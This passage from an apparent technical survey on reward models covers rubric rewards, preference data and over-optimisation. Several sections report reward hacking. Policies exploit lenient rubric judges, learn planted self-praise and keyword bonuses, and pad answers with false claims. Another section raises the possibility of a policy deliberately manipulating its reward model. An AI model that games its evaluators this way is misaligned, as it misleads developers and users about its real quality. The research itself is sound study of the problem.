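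These experiments used small models from 2023 and GPT-4 as the judge, so the win rates are now mainly of historical interest. The formula can also reward padding. Lengthening the 200-word answer to 400 words might cut its uniqueness to 0.7 and its relevance to 0.6, but its reward would still rise from 1.44 to 1.68. The practice of rewarding closed and open questions differently has held up better. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a recent study in which using checkable rewards for closed problems and written criteria for open questions worked better than using either alone.

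### Rubrics written for each prompt

Kim and Seo measured the same features for every open question. Later work mostly uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer and write a rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria. A second language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

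One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, and their weights total 5.3. One essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 mEq. An answer that met every other criterion but gave the wrong dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, although a doctor might consider it worthless.

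Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the rubric rows below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than the weighted sum.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
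| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by the model were as useful as those written by people, provided the model could read a reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights seemed unimportant.

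None of the alternatives in the table is a reward model fitted to preference labels, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics work as well as annotated comparisons. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the main results, so part of the improvement could come from answers that it scores higher than other graders would.

### Policies that exploit the judge

Three of the same researchers later helped test that possibility. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed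 on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

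The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for part of a compound criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses of this kind in a reward to study how policies find them. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of itself, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the sum. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following prompts, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words at about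 step 116, for a particular layout at about step 301, and for self-praise at about step 478.

The policy learned to exploit features sooner if they had accompanied good answers more often early in training. Favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training was already reinforcing them. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy took much longer to learn that it raised the reward. A developer could look for potential problems by checking which superficial features accompany high scores in the first few dozen steps.

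Self-praise also did the most harm. A policy trained on HealthBench prompts scored 47.4 on HealthBench without a planted bonus and 36.1 with the self-praise bonus, below the untrained model's 42.8. But the harm didn't always lower scores on general benchmarks. The policy that learned self-praise from instruction-following prompts scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses a model as judge, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus.

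### Faults in the rubric itself

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. When given the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

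This is probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. Criteria that an answer could meet by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required checking whether a claim was true, or that forbade something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This imbalance is probably common, because listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

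Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the imbalance and the decline as a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. The verdicts also came from model judges, which have tended to favour long answers, but that bias should have helped the trained policy.

### Proposed repairs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for loopholes in the rubric before training, so that nobody has to write penalties while the policy trains. A language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another model confirms that the answer is bad. A third rewrites the rubric until the bad answer loses marks. In one example, the original rubric only checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric adds a check for the continent.

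After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics from a single request to the same model and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method depends on the attacking model generating the tricks that a policy would find, and a policy can try many more answers than seven rounds allow.

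Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step, so that no criterion counts towards the reward every time. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep them comparable. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. A variant therefore drops similar criteria together.

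Qwen3 policies were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided the gold reward. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. An overly generous training judge can't explain the opposite trends in the medical scores, because generosity would only shift its scores by a constant.

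Dropout reduced the fall on science questions to between 16 and 18 points. Averaged over the last 200 steps, the gold score was 57.4% with half of the criteria dropped and 50.4% without dropout. But the policy trained without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training there would have helped more than dropout did.

Finding the peak normally requires the expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sample answers, and measure how much the probability of those answers under the policy falls when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. The signal can't measure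 anything the rubric leaves out.

### Dimensions compared with target examples

A classifier trained on target examples needs little compute to score an output. OmniScore, by contrast, runs several pretrained networks on every video, and a rubric reward needs a judge to read every answer. The judges that use the least compute are the easiest to exploit. Building a reward from chosen dimensions saves work when good scorers already exist, or when the aim can be described but examples of it are scarce.

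Developers who name the dimensions have more control over what the reward includes. In the earlier example of good and ornate images, they could leave ornament off the list. They have less control over how much each dimension counts, as OmniScore's weights showed.

Separate scores also make faults easier to trace. A developer can see from image B's three scores that it won on sharpness and that none of the scores measured anatomy. A classifier would return only a single confidence for B. To find out what produced it, the developer would have to compare many high-scoring images, then change the targets or the negatives and retrain.

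Target examples can penalise a duplicated limb even if nobody anticipated that fault. Suppose 20% of the policy's images have such a limb but only 1% of the targets do. The ideal classifier score then subtracts ln(0.99/0.80) − ln(0.01/0.20), or about 3.2, from any image with the fault. A trained classifier can apply this penalty only if its encoder detects the extra limb.

In the direct comparison on video, GAN-RM scored 81.38 on VBench, slightly below VideoDPO. But GAN-RM used half as many prompts, and three videos per prompt instead of four. With half its prompts, VideoDPO scored only 80.83. At a similar scale, then, a reward based on 500 stock clips did at least as well as one built from seven chosen dimensions.

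## What annotated preference data adds

Target examples, constructed pairs and lists of quality dimensions mostly set the standard for good outputs before the policy has produced any. An annotator who compares two of the policy's outputs is judging the behaviour that training will change.

### What a comparison contains

In the earlier example, a classifier trained on mostly ornate targets rewarded ornament far more than goodness. Suppose instead that annotators compare pairs of the policy's own outputs and judge only whether each is good. They pick the good output 90% of the time when only one is good, and pick at random otherwise. An ideal Bradley-Terry model then scores a good output ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than a bad one, and ornament has no effect on the score.

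This result doesn't depend on how many outputs are ornate. The Bradley-Terry loss fits the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and that share stays the same however often the pair appears. A density ratio, by contrast, changes whenever either of the two sets of outputs it compares does. Preference data has a smaller advantage when the sample is limited. If nearly all the good outputs in the sample happened to be ornate, the reward model could learn to reward either quality or ornateness.

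Comparisons also show how people trade one quality against another. Suppose one answer is accurate but dull and another is lively but contains a mistake. Target answers that are both accurate and lively give little guidance on which is worse. If 75% of annotators choose the accurate answer, it should score ln 3, or about 1.1, higher. Two acceptable answers may also be equally typical of the targets, even though most people would prefer one of them. A policy that already gives acceptable answers can improve only by learning such preferences.

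Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, tested self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which always treats a human-written answer as better than the policy's own. They used about 3,000 human answers, whereas SPIN originally used 50,000 examples. Averaged over four measures, SPIN did over 6% worse than training on pairs in which an evaluator had chosen both the better and the worse answer. The evaluator had learned from GPT's ratings, so the result supports comparing outputs but doesn't show that people have to do the comparing.

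### The number and accuracy of labels

Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. In their model, the chance of a correct label is sigmoid(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in quality and β is the annotators' skill. If the quality of answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of correct labels depends only on βσ, so doubling the spread of the answers raises that share as much as doubling the annotators' skill. The share is 67.5% when βσ is 1, 77.8% when βσ is 2 and 84.3% when βσ is about 3.2.

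They also prove that, under similar assumptions, annotators label more accurately on average when they compare answers to different prompts, because the gaps in quality are wider. But a policy has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and a reward model could get many cross-prompt pairs right just by learning which prompts tend to receive good answers.

Random mistakes make labels less informative without changing which answers the ideal reward model prefers. If annotators flip each label with probability ε, a trait's apparent effect on preference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For a weak effect, the number of labels needed to detect it grows by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². An error rate of 30% instead of 5% therefore requires about five times as many labels. More labels don't help with consistent mistakes, such as favouring longer answers, because the reward model only learns the bias more precisely.

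In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) varied the number of labelled pairs used to train a small scoring network on top of a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters. They used each resulting reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, then scored the picks with a separate, well-trained reward model. The average score rose from 0.68 with 100 labelled pairs to 1.43 with 1,000, and kept improving up to 50,000 pairs, the largest number they tried.

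*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu and colleagues (not the group behind GAN-RM), focused on label quality. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Annotators first checked a small set by hand. The team then tested a reward model on those pairs and searched the unchecked pool for pairs like the ones it got wrong. The search retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each error, and three if the model was right with a probability of 70%. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

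Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs. The reward model and the language models then filtered the remaining millions without further human work. Because human annotators never reviewed most of the data, the Skywork models are trained on human labels only in a loose sense.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The result with 12 million pairs is weak evidence about the value of extra human labels, because Liu and colleagues had assigned all pairs with original human labels to the first stage. Many of the discarded labels seem to have been backwards. When Liu and colleagues reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those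 pairs to the training data, the 8B model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

They also tested three ways of running the human annotation:

| What annotators had to work with | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No further annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

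Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before the methods were applied already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain annotation could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full method is probably real. In a related test, filtering by language models alone gained only 0.1 points. In the best human annotation, annotators could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

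### Stretching a small set of labels

A developer who can afford only a few annotations can use them to train an evaluator that labels more answers, instead of training the policy on them directly. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. The policy wrote four answers to each of up to 16,800 prompts, and GPT, standing in for a human expert, rated a sample of them. An evaluator trained on these ratings scored the other answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO.

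With 1,700 ratings, the evaluator could label about 15,000 useful pairs. The policy gained more than one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the same ratings directly as DPO labels gained less than 0.1 points. More ratings didn't always help, however:

| Answers rated | Change on AlpacaEval 2 | Change on MMLU with five examples |
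|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | −0.83 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.62 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.00 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +1.20 |

These figures are for a random sample of answers. The apparent decline on AlpacaEval 2 after 1,200 ratings is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may not be real.

Chen and colleagues also tried active learning, in which a program chooses what to send to the expert. Their program represents each answer, or just its prompt, as a point in space and picks points so that every unrated point is near a rated one, which spreads the ratings over different kinds of material. With 1,700 ratings, active learning added 0.3 to 0.4 points to the MMLU gain, again within the variation between runs.

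Tao and colleagues expand a small labelled set without writing any new text. They represent each answer as a list of numbers taken from a language model, compress the list, add random noise and decompress the result. They treat noisy copies of preferred answers as better than noisy copies of rejected ones. Starting from 1,000 human-labelled pairs, an eightfold expansion raised the score of the chosen answers from 1.43 to 2.20. The score reached at most 1.93 when the added data was real generated text labelled by a well-trained reward model.

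The noisy copies contain no new human judgements, so they probably help by stopping the scoring network from relying on accidental details of the original pairs. Real labels still helped more. Expanding 100 pairs fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real pairs gave 1.43.

### AI judges against human annotators

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without new human comparisons. For each of 20,582 prompts, a language model writes an answer, then writes a related but different prompt and answers that too. The second answer counts as the worse answer to the original prompt. The judge, based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, writes up to 15 verdicts on each pair. It is then trained on one of the verdicts that pick the intended winner, and the improved judge writes the verdicts for the next round.

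For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same judge on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, an older benchmark of answer pairs:

| Round of training | Constructed pairs | HelpSteer2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 88.3% | – |

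The judge trained on human labels was ahead for two rounds, and the judge trained on constructed pairs finished with a small lead. After four rounds, the judge trained on constructed pairs was better on difficult chat questions (80.3% against 77.2%), while the one trained on human labels was better on reasoning (85.1% against 82.2%). A judge trained on both kinds of data reached 85.8% after one round, barely above the one trained on human labels alone.

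Human preferences had already influenced the supposedly label-free judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that is "already reasonably aligned" to human preferences, and their results suggest that the judge relied heavily on this. All the training prompts came from a reasoning category, yet accuracy on safety questions rose from 69.2% to 85.7% in the first round. Pairs about reasoning can hardly have taught the judge what is unsafe, so they more likely made it better at applying what it had learned earlier.

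More recent AI judges write out long chains of reasoning before they decide. Liu and colleagues compared one, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort, with their 8B reward model on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer. o3-mini was right more often on reasoning (89.8% against 75.5%) and coding (100% against 78.6%). The reward model was better on knowledge (76.6% against 67.5%) and slightly better on mathematics. On a separate set of human preferences, the reward model agreed with people 77.3% of the time and GPT-4o 67.7%. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may have closed the gap. But the pattern is plausible, since it is easier to work out by reasoning whether code is correct than which of two sound answers people will prefer.

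### What annotated data gets wrong

A single score doesn't show how much people disagree. If 60% of annotators like short answers and 40% like detailed ones, the ideal Bradley-Terry score favours short answers by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy trained hard on that score will give short answers to everyone. More data may not help much. Liu and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which more data improved reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

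Labels also contain shortcuts. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. The model's scores correlated strongly with answer length, and less strongly with an agreeable tone and flattery of the user.

RM-Bench measures how much a reward model relies on style. In its easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style; in its normal pairs, both answers have the same style; and in its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50%.

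| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| PRISM, 8B | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen, 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

Ye and colleagues propose PRISM as a remedy. It measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, and penalises any correlation between them and the reward. It also raises the target score difference when two answers have similar features, which gives those pairs more weight in training. This second change has little effect at the published settings. For a pair whose scores differ by 0.8, the training weight rises from 0.31 to at most 0.33.

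PRISM brought the correlations with length, tone and flattery close to zero, and its policies had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those of three other reward models. Yet it scored below chance on the hard pairs, so style must influence it in ways these correlations don't measure. The measured features also seem to include helpfulness, as rated by a language model, which is odd to remove from a reward. The large Skywork-V2 model did much better with no special loss, which suggests careful labelling can remove more of the bias than a penalty.

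Labels may not suit a policy if they rate outputs from another source. Chen and colleagues had GPT rate the policy's own answers in their main experiment, but they also tried ratings of about 3,000 human-written answers. Most of these received high scores, so balancing the scores left only 200 to train the evaluator. Training with this evaluator lowered the policy's score by 5.7 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks answered without written working, while using 200 ratings of the policy's own answers raised it by 1.3. With written working, the two sets of ratings led to nearly the same score. Wang and colleagues add that labels go out of date as models improve, because annotators judged the mistakes of weaker models.

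### What accuracy on held-out labels predicts

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with unseen human labels. Liu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Wen and colleagues (2024), that argue RewardBench scores are only weakly, and sometimes inversely, related to results in use. Their own survey of 31 leading open reward models supports part of this. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, average scores on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

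*Self-Taught Evaluators* shows that measured improvement depends heavily on the test. Five rounds of training raised the judge's RewardBench score by 12.9 points, but its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. In the Llama-2 experiments, more ratings kept improving the evaluator's accuracy on held-out ratings, even where the policy's results on AlpacaEval 2 stopped improving.

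This is partly because accuracy averages over all pairs, while selection depends on the highest score. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs have a flaw, and the reward model wrongly ranks these above everything else. Only about 4% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed output, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most four points. But 28% of 16-output samples contain at least one flawed output, and best-of-16 selection will pick a flawed output from each of them.

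RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers, which is closer to how developers use reward models. A model that gets 90% of pairs right, with independent errors, would rank the best answer above three others only 73% of the time. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% on RewardBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2. But the answers in RewardBench 2 still come from a fixed collection instead of the policy in training. In the 2026 GRPO experiment by Fan and colleagues, training with the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model produced better policies on MATH than training with the 8-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model scores lower on RewardBench 2. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on the ranking, but with only one run of each, it doesn't prove that the smaller model is better.

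### What else differs between the methods

A gap between two reward models may come largely from their underlying language models rather than from the source of their labels. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 26 million pairs, and the resulting reward models averaged 79.3 and 85.8, respectively, over seven benchmarks. This 6.5-point gap is about twice the gain from the best annotation method in their controlled test.

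The form of the reward model matters too. With HelpSteer2 labels, Wang and colleagues' judge, which writes out its judgements, reached 87.0% on RewardBench, while a published classifier built on a model of the same family and size reached 88.8%. This 1.8-point gap is larger than the judge's final gain from using constructed pairs instead of human labels. Similarly, the lead of altered captions over RLAIF-V shrank or disappeared once the whole model was trained.

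Studies that change the labels often also change the amount of data and the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues drew their constructed pairs from 20,582 prompts, about twice the number of annotations in HelpSteer2, and chose prompts that they expected to be difficult. When they built verdicts from other material, such as coding prompts or mathematics problems, one round of training reached 79.3% to 79.6% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for the reasoning prompts. How developers then train the policy can matter as much. In one case, 1,700 ratings were nearly useless as direct labels but effective for training an evaluator. Training also differed between DiffusionDPO, which used one round, and GAN-RM, which used three.

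The model used to judge these comparisons has usually been trained on preference labels itself. Tao and colleagues used a Skywork reward model as their gold reward, so a higher score in their experiments means closer agreement with that model. This could favour a reward model with the same bias towards length or layout. They partly addressed the problem by fine-tuning policies on the selected answers and using GPT-4 to compare the results. GPT-4 chose the policy trained with their method over the one trained with generated text 61% of the time, but it may share some of the same biases.

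## How policies over-optimise a fixed reward model

All reward models make mistakes, even those trained on careful human labels, and the mistakes matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Choosing the higher-scoring of two outputs seldom yields one that the reward model badly overrates, but choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000, or training a policy for thousands of steps, often does.

### Why the score outruns quality

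An output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both are true. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The best-scoring of ten outputs then has an average score of 2.18, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. A perfect reward model would have picked an output with an average quality of 1.54. For this kind of error, Gao and colleagues show that the share of any gain in score that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

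Such noise makes optimisation less efficient but not harmful, since expected quality still rises whenever the score does. But quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the reward models must have had other faults. The researchers attribute most of the fall to the policy producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

A shortcut can fail on outputs unlike those in the training data. Suppose the training answers run to 300 words at most, and quality rises by a point with every 100 words. The reward model learns to give a point per 100 words. If quality falls by a point for every 100 words beyond 300, a 600-word answer gets a reward of 6 but has a quality of 0, and no comparison in the training data could have shown this. Shortcuts can also fail on ordinary outputs. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but a policy can raise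 its reward by adding words without adding information.

If the reward model doesn't measure some dimension of quality, the policy can sacrifice that dimension for anything the model does measure. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which, under certain conditions, the resulting loss has no limit, whatever the optimisation method.

More data of the same kind reduces random error in the reward model. It corrects the model's reliance on a shortcut feature only if it includes good outputs that lack the feature or poor outputs that have it. It can't teach the model about an aspect of quality that the labels or target examples don't reflect.

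### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human labels, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

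Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. The results fitted two formulas:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a measures how fast quality rises at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it and found that it still held up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

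In an invented best-of-N example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks where a − 2bd = 0, at d = 2. The divergence there is d² = 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 samples under the formula log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
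| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Best-of-N reaches 83% of the maximum gain with ten samples, and with a thousand the gain is only 5% below the maximum. Over-optimisation by best-of-N is therefore slow and takes a lot of compute when b is this small. Studies that stop at ten or sixteen samples will usually miss it, unless the reward model is much worse than in this example.

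Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, because each step builds on the last and many of the changes are unrelated to the reward. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore extreme for best-of-N but modest for reinforcement learning. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against the reward model's score, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between score and gold reward and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

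Larger reward models have a smaller b under both methods. In the example, halving b to 0.125 would double the maximum gain and move the peak from 147 samples to 24 million. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depends on the reward model's size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model comes from less over-optimisation.

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave no more gold reward than one pass. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels are equally robust to optimisation, whether a larger model or more data produced that loss. This may not conflict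 with the poor record of benchmark scores as predictors, because all these reward models learned from one judge's labels on one policy's outputs, and the held-out pairs came from the same source.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold reward, but both policies' gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds more widely, a developer could find the stopping point with a small policy and reuse it for a large one. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and they warn that a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately might not follow these curves.

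### Later tests of the curves

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with openly available language models and found the same rise and fall. It also tested a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. The original experiment had no such errors because its judge always marked the higher-scoring answer as better.

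The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes it in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the formula to GPT-4's verdicts, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The paper also tested a correction for answer length, the best-known shortcut. The correction changed how much quality the policy gained for a given KL divergence, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing a known shortcut evidently leaves the policy with others to exploit. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

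These tests all concern text. The image studies described below plot scores against training steps instead of KL divergence, so they can show whether a policy over-optimises but not whether its scores follow the same formulas.

### Human labels do not prevent the problem

In the 2022 experiment, the policy over-optimised the reward models even though they had learned from error-free labels supplied by the same judge that later graded the policy. Better labels alone can't solve the problem, because a finite set of comparisons provides little information about outputs very different from the ones compared.

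Policies also over-optimise reward models trained on human labels. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer raised the policy's score on the second. Over-optimisation may start earlier than this test shows, because both reward models would share any bias common to the annotators, such as a preference for confident answers.

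Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, using PickScore as the reward. PickScore is a scorer fitted to about a million human choices. The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but expert evaluators judged the trained model's images to be lower in quality than the original model's, where quality meant realistic detail, coherent structure and freedom from distortions.

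Mao and colleagues also trained SD3 on a narrower reward, which measured how accurately a program could read the words in its pictures. Accuracy rose from 58% to 91%, but the evaluators rated both aesthetics and image quality lower than before this training. They judged only finished policies, so we can't tell from the study when quality began to fall. But in both cases it fell below its starting level, which corresponds to a point beyond d = 4 in the worked example.

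### Artifacts in text-to-image training

Hong and colleagues, whose January 2026 study supplied the test of 202 image pairs, used that test to explain what they saw during training. They trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preference
- an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present
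- a vision-language model, called ORM, that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPS and the detector together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight measures along the way, including HPS, the detector and ORM themselves.

Each reward improved the measures most similar to it and harmed others. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate object counts and placement. The plots for this run stop at 1,200 steps because the scores collapsed soon afterwards. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes centred on a single object, with lower aesthetic scores. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

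All four rewards also led to structural artifacts, including a human body with a bear's head. The 202 pairs suggest two reasons. The detector gave the clean and the damaged image the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149, so a policy trained on either would usually lose no reward by drawing an extra arm. Two other widely used scorers, an aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, which measures technical image quality, gave the damaged image the higher score in 118 and 122 pairs respectively. These counts are too high to be plausibly due to chance, so both scorers probably respond to something that accompanies artifacts, perhaps busier detail.

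The proposed remedy is to add ArtifactReward, the artifact detector built from about 200 images, to each of these rewards. Hong and colleagues then had GPT-4o score the trained policies' images for realism on a public set of prompts:

| Reward used in training | 1B | 1B, ArtifactReward added | 7B | 7B, ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
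| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The larger generator trained on HPS is the clearest case of over-optimisation. Its aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and its agreement with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. The smaller generator improved in realism under every reward, despite the artifacts, because it started from a much lower level and still had room to improve. A reward can therefore help a weak policy even if it harms a stronger one.

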